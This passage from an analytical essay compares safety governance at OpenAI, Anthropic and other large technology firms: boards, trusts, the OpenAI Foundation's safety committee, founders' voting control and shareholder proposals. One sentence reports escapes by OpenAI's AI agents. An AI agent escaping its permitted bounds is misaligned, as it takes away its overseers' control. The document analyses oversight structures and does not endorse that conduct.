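Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued to remove Altman and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A ruling in his favour could have made the nonprofit's original purpose legally enforceable.

The court never reached that question. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had filed his claims about the charity too late, and the judge adopted the finding two days later. Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the remaining questions once they found a claim out of time, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. So they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

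The case continues on other grounds. Musk and his company xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example by discouraging investors from backing rivals. The judge has doubted whether these claims can succeed in such a competitive industry, but she asked for fuller arguments. OpenAI has filed counterclaims, and in July the court appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. Musk has asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so he can appeal at once. Mondaq's account, which runs to August 2026, reports no such judgment and no notice of appeal.

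### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI (2024) announced a new Safety and Security Committee. The company had recently started training its next frontier model. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board.

The committee was not independent of management. Its four directors were Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five original members were senior employees, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Six of the nine therefore worked for OpenAI, and five of those six reported directly or indirectly to Altman. In the biology example, several of them would have been reviewing their own tests. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

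OpenAI changed the committee in September. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that the new committee could oversee safety evaluations for major models and delay a release until OpenAI had addressed the committee's concerns. Engadget connects the change to criticism of OpenAI for disbanding its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

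This was a real gain in authority, but how the committee uses it is harder to judge from outside. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra, and that Kolter had made no public comment on the escapes by OpenAI's AI agents that summer. A committee may have good reasons for keeping its discussions private, but outsiders then cannot tell whether it examined a release carefully or approved it as a matter of routine.

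### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and concentrated on charity in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise their states' charities, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge.

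OpenAI completed a revised version of the plan on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a formal statement that she did not object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Both had obtained conditions first. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's conditions, and a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out California's.

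| Question | Terms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors? | The Foundation's board alone | Lasts only while the Foundation holds its special Class N shares |
| Who can remove them? | The Foundation's board, or shareholders by a two-thirds vote | Shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Who can halt a release? | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Outsiders cannot read its full mandate |
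| What may directors weigh in safety decisions? | Only the mission | Does not cover other decisions, such as lobbying |
| Who can weaken the Foundation's rights? | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice of the main changes |

#### Stakes

OpenAI valued the Foundation's original 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, at roughly 27%.

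According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity before the restructuring. But it also had a right to all profits above the caps OpenAI had set for its investors. It gave up that right in exchange for the larger stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Outsiders can't tell whether the public got a good price because they don't know how many shares the warrant covers.

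Not For Private Gain, whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, warns that the warrant could make the safety committee favour speed. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of nearly 17% a year. Holding one model back for eight weeks would take only about 1% of the 15 years. The warrant therefore gives the Foundation little reason to resist a single delay, but more reason to resist a rule that slows the whole company for years.

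#### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's power over appointments comes from its Class N shares, and the company can't create other shares with a vote on directors unless the Foundation agrees in writing.

The Foundation has less exclusive power over removing directors, because two-thirds of the shareholders' votes can remove one it wants to keep. If votes follow the original economic stakes, the Foundation and Microsoft together held 53%, so the other shareholders could not have removed a director alone. With Microsoft's support, they would have had 74%, which is enough. Given the dilution estimated earlier for the March 2026 funding round, the other shareholders now hold about 55% and would still need Microsoft.

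This gives Microsoft some leverage over a director who blocks a profitable launch, but it is slow to use. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose all three replacements. A director might still prefer to avoid a fight over removal.

#### The committee's place and powers

The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair can't be a voting director of the company. The committee can order safeguards or halt a release even when the risk is below the company's own thresholds, so it could hold back the biology model after managers had decided that the model's help was not "substantial". Few boards can so directly overrule managers who interpret a threshold narrowly.

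California's memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions, whereas the Preparedness Framework describes something closer to a veto. The memorandum does not make clear which power the committee has, because it defines the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. The board set out the committee's authority in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal.

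Kolter is allowed to attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information as its directors. This access helps only if managers have told the directors more than "no statistically significant uplift".

The Foundation has another, possibly more important, way to get information. The company must give it, free of charge, the staff, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could ask the Foundation to borrow the biology testers and run a larger trial. This comes close to the independent staff and budget that Caputo recommends, provided the Foundation's directors are willing to insist on getting these resources.

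#### The mission-only rule

When directors decide questions of safety and security, they are allowed to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. For other decisions, they balance interests as directors of any public benefit corporation do.

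This rule is much stricter than an ordinary company's, and it would rule out the argument that holding back the biology model loses too many sales. But a director could still argue for the launch on the basis of the mission. They can sincerely think that OpenAI serves humanity best by staying ahead of less careful developers, or that it needs revenue to pay for safety research.

The rule applies to directors, but executives make most release decisions. Altman is both a director and an executive, so he has to put profit aside when he votes as a director. The memorandum does not expressly extend the rule to the managers who decide whether a test result crosses a threshold.

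### What the attorneys general can enforce

Disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority.

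The OpenAI Foundation must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to study such a change and charge the Foundation for their reasonable costs. The Foundation does not need his permission, so if he objects he has to be ready to sue before the 21 days end.

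Both attorneys general also have older powers over charities. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the two offices could step in if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

An attorney general could prove some breaches much more easily than others. Anyone can check whether Kolter has joined the company's board or whether the Foundation gave notice of a change. To challenge the release of the biology model, an attorney general would first have to find out that nine volunteers had succeeded instead of five. The office would then have to persuade a court that the directors had neglected their duties, even though experts could reasonably disagree about what the trial showed. The memorandum does not entitle California to notice of a launch or of a change to the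 Preparedness Framework.

The threat of a lawsuit still has some value, because directors who know that an attorney general may ask for their reasons are more likely to write them down. Not For Private Gain proposes that the two offices require written reasons for important releases, which would make a later challenge much easier.

### Critics and the overlapping boards

The most serious objection is that the Foundation supervises a company run largely by the same people. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

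The board did try to impose its authority in November 2023, so Weissman's history is slightly oversimplified. But the way that attempt ended strengthens his objection. Most of the Foundation's directors now also sit on the company's board, so a director who wanted to replace that board would be asking most of her colleagues to remove themselves.

OpenAI defends the overlap by saying it keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards hear about a product early and can raise a problem before it becomes a dispute between two organisations. A fully separate Foundation might know so little about the business that managers could easily steer it, as the research on outside directors at opaque companies suggests. But a director who has spent months approving budgets based on a new model must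 then judge its safety as if she had no interest in its sales.

California's answer was annual training on the duties directors owe to each board. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Training may help a director who is confused about her role, but it does little for one who understands her role and is reluctant to upset her colleagues.

The overlap also affects the safety committee, because the Foundation's board can change the committee's authority after giving notice to California, and most directors who would vote on the change also sit on the company's board. Kolter's separate seat protects his independence from the company more than it protects the committee's powers.

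The company must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain also fears that the board will overlook directors' business ties with OpenAI, and it doubts that part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts.

In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The restructuring conditions keep the Charter as a guide to carrying out the mission. But OpenAI did not put the promise into the new company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that the promise therefore does not legally bind the company.

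Even so, the group called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, under which the nonprofit would have had no special say over safety. The outcome is weaker than the structure before 2025, under which the nonprofit managed the whole business and its mission came before profit in every decision. The mission now comes first only in decisions about safety and security.

### New directors and a delayed listing

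The Foundation had until 28 October 2026 to have a second director with no vote on the company's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano in September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes his role at the company as a non-voting observer. California's memorandum had called for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which suggests moving somebody off the company's board. Appointing a newcomer satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement but leaves the existing overlap between the two boards unchanged.

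Christiano also joined the safety committee. While working at OpenAI, he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgements. He left in 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He could question the biology testers without needing management to explain their methods, which few outside directors can do.

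In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He said developers could act on their own, including by slowing down where necessary, and asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify.

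A single director can't halt a release. If the rest of the committee is still Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, three of its five members also vote on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade at least one of those three to halt a release.

The other recent appointments added to the board's financial experience. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial services company BNY, would join both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their arrival to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

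OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June. It said then that it had not decided when to list and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, O'Brien reports. Asked in early November whether OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027, Brockman replied "I think so", according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

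A stock market listing would not by itself end the agreement with California or the Foundation's right to appoint directors. But if new shares or sales by Microsoft took the combined holding of Microsoft and the Foundation below a third, other shareholders could remove a director over the objections of both.

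## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and founders who hold votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who choose most of the company's directors but do not sit on the board themselves. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it supervises.

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it could elect most of the board. But a board can dismiss a chief executive no matter who elects its directors.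 Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there.

### The design of 2023

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic lets its directors weigh the public's interests against profit. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the public has little power over a director who ignores its interests. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to add "a different kind of stockholder" that would hold directors to both goals. It wanted the trustees to make sure, for instance, that executives had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market, but it did not expect them to take part in everyday business.

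The trust's power comes from a special share, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years, regardless of fundraising. It also gave its newer investors a director of their own.

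Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which under Delaware law serves a goal instead of particular people. It therefore lacks the beneficiaries who can sue the trustees of most trusts for neglecting them. Its goal is the same as the company's, so the trustees have to consider stockholders' returns as well as the public. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must treat safety as their only concern when they decide safety questions. Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of its stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public.

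Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. These terms are nearly the opposite of the long, protected terms Yoshino and Lemos recommend for outside bodies. Within a year, the other trustees could drop a trustee who makes trouble, but management can't.

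The trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic may sometimes refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. A trustee would have to know about the biology trial to ask for its results, but neither exception would easily cover them, so if she asked, she should learn that nine volunteers had succeeded instead of five.

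The trust also gets advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of handing a sufficiently capable model to somebody else and transferring a majority of the company's shares, but does not include an ordinary launch among them.

Because the trust was an experiment, Anthropic wanted a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected that by then it would need fewer corrections and the stakes would be higher.

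### How the trust filled its seats

In December 2023 the trust could still elect only one of five directors. By October 2026 it could elect four of seven. The steps in between depended on dates and fundraising milestones that Anthropic left out of its announcement, so readers of the announcement could not tell when the trust was slow to use a right it already had. Its use of those rights is easier to follow:

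| Date | Change | Directors in office chosen by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |
| 7 October 2026 | Kreps's seat is still empty | 3 of 6 |

Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops concludes by elimination that the trust did. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) dates the announcement of Narasimhan's appointment to 14 April. His arrival gave directors appointed by the trust a majority, which they lost when Kreps left the following month.

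This mattered because, as loops describes it, the company's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie among the directors, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trust had the right to elect a majority, but it left one seat empty for more than four months and so lost much of its practical power. During that time, its three directors could have voted to block the biology model and the other three to launch it, and Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote on whether to overrule his own decision.

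### Criticism of the trust

Complaints about empty seats go back to 2024. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one critic found it "pretty concerning" that the trust had not replaced two of its original trustees. Jason Matheny had left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's safety committee, had left in April 2024. The trust had also not filled a vacant board seat.

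By October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, is the chair and the only original trustee left. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October.

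Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trustees look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair description of their careers, but it may not be a serious fault, because trustees mainly have to choose good directors and notice when those directors stop asking questions. Someone who ran a central bank through a financial crisis may do that well. But trustees without a background in AI testing will depend more on outside reviewers to tell them whether the biology result matters.

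The secrecy of the terms is harder to defend. In October, loops pointed out that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement could in principle require the trust to choose directors in a certain way. loops expected that the stock market listing might lead Anthropic to publish both, but argued that it should publish them immediately.

Anthropic generally answers doubts about the trust by saying that it never presented the design as finished. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment that it wasn't yet ready to recommend to others, and said that phasing in the trust's powers would allow it to correct mistakes. It also argued that a young company works best without too many people to consult. These are decent reasons to start slowly and to have some way to amend the trust. But they don't explain why outsiders shouldn't know how many votes an amendment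 takes, and the experiment Anthropic described didn't include leaving a seat empty.

### The founders' share

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders no special votes. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts and finds that Anthropic added the founders' share in a later one. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reports that in late September 2026 the company was asking its shareholders to approve the change.

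Since the listing Anthropic has had five classes of shares, which Anthropic describes on the cover of its October filing:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
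| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Any four of Founder LLC's seven members can usually direct the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Some decisions need a larger majority. Benjamin Mann, an early employee often called a co-founder, is not a member.

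The founders also have ordinary votes through their Class A shares. Each holds about 3.2% of the class, counting some stock options, and all seven together hold roughly 22%. Class A carries 49.9% of the general vote, so these shares add about 11 percentage points to the founders' total. If the founders cast all their votes together, they control around 61% of the general vote.

Before the listing, holders of common shares elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats, and the founders have a majority of that vote, so outside investors can no longer fill a seat without the founders' agreement.

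When the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, subject to a quorum. A proposal that won 60% of the Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F votes. The seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, so this would happen only if someone abstained or left. If one founder left and the other six split evenly, public investors could decide the matter. Legal 500's columnist, a lawyer who has taken companies public, had not thought of letting public investors break a tie.

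### Committees after the listing

As a controlled company, Anthropic doesn't need an independent nominating committee, and KSL reports that its committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. This role doesn't let her choose the trust's four directors. But at many companies the nominating committee also recommends who sits on the other committees, and if Anthropic follows that practice, its president will have a say in who oversees safety.

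The trust put both members of the safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, on the board. That makes them more independent of the founders than a director whom the founders could vote out. But the committee has no formal role in a model launch, so to stop one they would have to go to the full board, where they have two of the seven votes.

### If the trustees oppose a launch

Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that the biology model's help is not "substantial", and the trustees disagree. The trustees can't order a delay. According to Popular AI, Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. The founders can't settle the matter with their 50.1% either, because stockholders don't vote on launches. The two executives keep the decision unless the board takes it from them. They don't need the trust's approval,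 because they are relying on their reading of the test and not on what competitors sell.

The trustees can ask to see the data and request an outside review, but the launch doesn't have to wait for the reviewers. Their best chance of stopping it is to persuade all four directors they elect, who can outvote the other three. If one of the four sides with the executives, the launch goes ahead by four votes to three.

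The trust can then remove that director and elect another. This is its strongest power, and a director who knows about it will hesitate to ignore the trustees. But the power is hard to use in three weeks. Removing the director leaves the vote tied at three to three until a successor arrives, and if the current charter keeps the old rule on ties, the chief executive wins. The trust took more than four months to replace Kreps. To make the threat credible before a launch, it would need a candidate who had already agreed to serve and could quickly understand a disputed biology trial.

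Suppose it succeeds, the board votes to wait, and the chief executive launches anyway. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss him. The four directors it elects can dismiss him if they act together, and unlike OpenAI's directors, they would not face removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders. But Amodei could remain a director, because the founders' votes fill his seat, and the staff could threaten to leave with him. The trust's directors would have a stronger legal position than OpenAI's board had in 2023, but they might still face the same threat.

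The trustees could also be more eager to launch a model than the founders are. Their purpose includes stockholders' returns, so the directors they elect might think that a cautious chief executive is delaying a useful model without enough reason. Four of these directors could order the launch over the founders' objections. A trustee with no financial stake in the company won't necessarily worry more about pathogens than a founder does.

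### If investors demand a launch

Suppose the executives hold the model back for a year and the share price falls by a third. Investors who objected could put forward a proposal or try to replace directors. Even if every Class A holder except the founders supported them, they would have about 39% of the vote against the founders' 61%. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

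A takeover of the kind that worried Hart and Zingales would also fail. A bidder who bought every Class A share that the founders don't own still couldn't elect a director against their wishes. If Amazon and Google sold their non-voting shares to outsiders, those shares would generally gain votes. But Class A's total share of the vote would stay at 49.9%, so the new votes would dilute other investors without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

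Investors would do best if the founders disagreed with each other, because a deadlock in Founder LLC could let investors fill the three ordinary seats. If the founders sided with the investors instead, the result would be much the same. Three directors would favour a launch, and neither group could vote out the other four. In either case, the investors and any founders who supported them would have to persuade one of the trust's directors.

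The prospectus makes it harder for investors to claim that they weren't warned. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. Investors can still sue, but directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to put other interests ahead of those of shareholders.

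Shareholders can also sell their shares, which doesn't change any votes but makes issuing new shares a less effective way to raise money. The founders' share of the votes removes only the pressure that comes through voting, so employees and suppliers such as Amazon can still exert pressure.

### If founders and staff try to override the trust

The founders can't remove the trust's power by ordinary means. Under Delaware's general rules, the board must approve a change to the charter before the stockholders vote on it. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class also gets a separate vote. The trust elects most of the board and owns the only Class T share, so it could normally block the change either through the board or in the class vote. An override is possible only if Anthropic's governing documents already provide for one.

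Mowshowitz writes that, under the October filing, the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. He gives no voting threshold, and Anthropic amended the filing before it sold any shares. The filing's cover is consistent with his claim but doesn't establish it. There Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors, which implies exceptions, and that employees' Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters", which it doesn't list. Libnanews reports that, under the final prospectus, the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment, but doesn't specify them. None of these sources quotes the clause itself, so the claim that founders and employees can override the trust remains unconfirmed, as does the size of the vote they would need.

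The earlier documents don't settle it either. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post about an older version of the certificate, quotes a clause with two alternative sets of thresholds. The first required a vote of the founders' shares, along with at least half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the votes of other preferred shares. The second required 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's. The post doubted that this was the supermajority rule Anthropic had announced, and suggested that the rule might be in the unpublished trust agreement. Two years later, loops found no override in the certificate then in force. That certificate did allow the Class T share to be turned into an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent.

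If Mowshowitz is right, the important change is whose agreement the founders need. Outside investors want returns, but they don't report to the founders. Employees do, and many own shares that a delayed launch could make less valuable. At OpenAI in 2023, it took only days for about 90% of the staff to sign the letter demanding Altman's return. A rule requiring the consent of 75% or even 85% of employees would not have stopped them.

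Anthropic's staff might behave differently. Some joined because of the company's safety commitments and would be reluctant to help dismantle a body meant to protect those commitments. A secret ballot would also make it easier to side with the trustees than it was to refuse to sign a letter that colleagues could read. Giving employees a vote may therefore protect the trust from founders acting alone. How well it does so depends on the threshold, whether the ballot is secret, and whether any outsiders have to agree.

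An override would probably come too late to save a launch three weeks away, but the possibility of one would influence trustees earlier. If they know that the founders and staff can take away their powers, they have a reason to reserve their objections for the worst cases, and they may misjudge which cases those are.

### Protection from investors, exposure to founders

The founders' votes protect the scaling policy very well from shareholders who want a model released. They also add to the founders' power over launches, but by less than their 50.1% of the vote would imply, because founders who are executives already made those decisions before the listing, and four united directors can still overrule them. The founders can't use their votes to rewrite the policy, since changes need the board's approval.

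The trust's power to choose directors doesn't guarantee a strict safety policy, because those directors decide how much protection to give. Version 3.0 of the scaling policy, which dropped the pledge to pause, needed the board's approval in February 2026, when the trust had already chosen several directors. The directors may have had good reasons for approving it.

The founders' votes can also block shareholders who want more caution. An index fund could propose that Anthropic publish the trust agreement or commission larger safety trials. Four founders could normally defeat that proposal, just as they could defeat one to launch sooner, so investors on either side would have to rely on persuasion.

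Much therefore depends on what the founders want. Each has pledged to give away 80% of his or her Anthropic shares. At the offer price, that would leave about $4 billion of a stake worth nearly $20 billion, so the pledge weakens the financial motive to launch but doesn't remove it. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. It seemed to Mowshowitz that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so the document is weak evidence either way.

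### When the founders leave

The founders' share has no expiry date, and a founder can keep a say over it after giving away most of his or her stock (up to 98%, according to Lichtenberg). The share starts to lapse only when there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes it back without paying for it. The founders' voting control could therefore last about 18 months after the fifth of the seven leaves. While three founders remain, two of them could direct most general votes at the company.

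Once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election at a time. If the three ordinary seats are spread evenly, shareholders could replace only one director a year. The trust will still elect the majority, because its Class T share doesn't lapse. Investors who want a launch will no longer face a founders' veto, so the scaling policy will depend much more on whether the trustees fill their seats promptly and choose directors who will say no to a launch.

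## Companies with dispersed shareholders and companies run by founders

At Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, shareholders elect every director, with one vote per share, and no shareholder holds much more than 9% of the shares. None of the three has anything like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, one or two founders hold most of the votes. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of whether a controlling owner makes a safety framework easier or harder to keep, although each group has only three companies.

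### Board oversight at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft's board has four committees, and Microsoft's *Board Committees* describes all their members as independent. According to the company's reports on responsible AI, that subject falls under the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The committee is also responsible for environmental sustainability and corporate social responsibility, so directors who wanted to discuss the biology model would have to make time for it among topics such as carbon emissions.

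Nvidia's board has committees for audit, pay and nominations. Amazon's has those three and a security committee, which could reasonably examine whether criminals can steal a model's weights. In April 2024 Amazon also appointed Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, to its board. Ng could question the biology testers without help from management, but outsiders can't infer from a director's expertise how cautious he will be, and Ng has long been sceptical of warnings about extreme risks from AI.

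Directors at all three companies approve large acquisitions and the chief executive's pay. None of the three frameworks requires them to approve a model.

Microsoft's board has used pay to hold executives accountable for security. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into US officials' email accounts on Microsoft's systems, and in 2024 a federal review board blamed the company's weak security culture. Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. Microsoft's board also roughly halved chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus to $5.2 million, at his request. His total pay still rose by 63%, to about $79 million, because most of it came in shares. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* presents the company's wider security programme as a response to changing threats.

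This shows that a board without a controlling owner can penalize executives for a failure. But the board acted after a publicly known break-in and a damning government report. If Microsoft released the biology model by interpreting the test leniently, there might be no such report for years.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders can raise a subject by putting a proposal to the annual meeting. Six of the ten items at Microsoft's 2025 meeting came from shareholders. A proposal there passes with a majority of the votes cast (Microsoft, 2025), but most shareholder proposals are only advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass.

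The main AI proposals of 2024 all failed. The table includes Apple and Netflix because their shares are also widely held.

| Meeting | Request | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI | 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation produced or spread by AI | 17% |
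| Netflix, June 2024 | Report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation produced or spread by AI | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the risks of how it obtains data for AI | 36% |

The results at Meta and Alphabet understate support among ordinary shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes. If he voted against the proposal, it won more than 40% of everyone else's votes. If Larry Page and Sergey Brin voted against the proposal at Alphabet, it won more than a third of the remaining votes there.

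These votes are poor evidence of how shareholders would react to a delayed model. None of the six proposals asked a company to follow its safety framework or to give directors a vote on releases. Five asked for a report, which costs a large company almost nothing. The sixth asked Amazon to change who oversees AI, and nine-tenths of the votes went against it. Amazon's board had argued that it and its existing committees already provided that oversight.

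It also became easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, stopped ruling on most requests from companies to exclude proposals for the 2026 season. A company could then rely largely on its own lawyers' opinion to exclude a proposal.

### Index funds and caution

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, together hold about 20% of Microsoft. If all three opposed the December 2024 proposal, it would have passed had they voted for it instead. Their funds own shares in nearly every listed company, which should in theory make them more cautious about AI than other shareholders.

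Suppose a fund has $1 trillion in holdings, including $50 billion in one AI developer. A delay that lowers the developer's value by 1% costs the fund $500 million. A disaster that destroys the developer and a tenth of the fund's other holdings costs it $145 billion. The fund therefore gains if the delay lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.34 percentage points. An investor whose only holding is $50 billion in the developer also loses $500 million from the delay, but she would lose only $50 billion in the disaster, so she gains only if the delay lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point.

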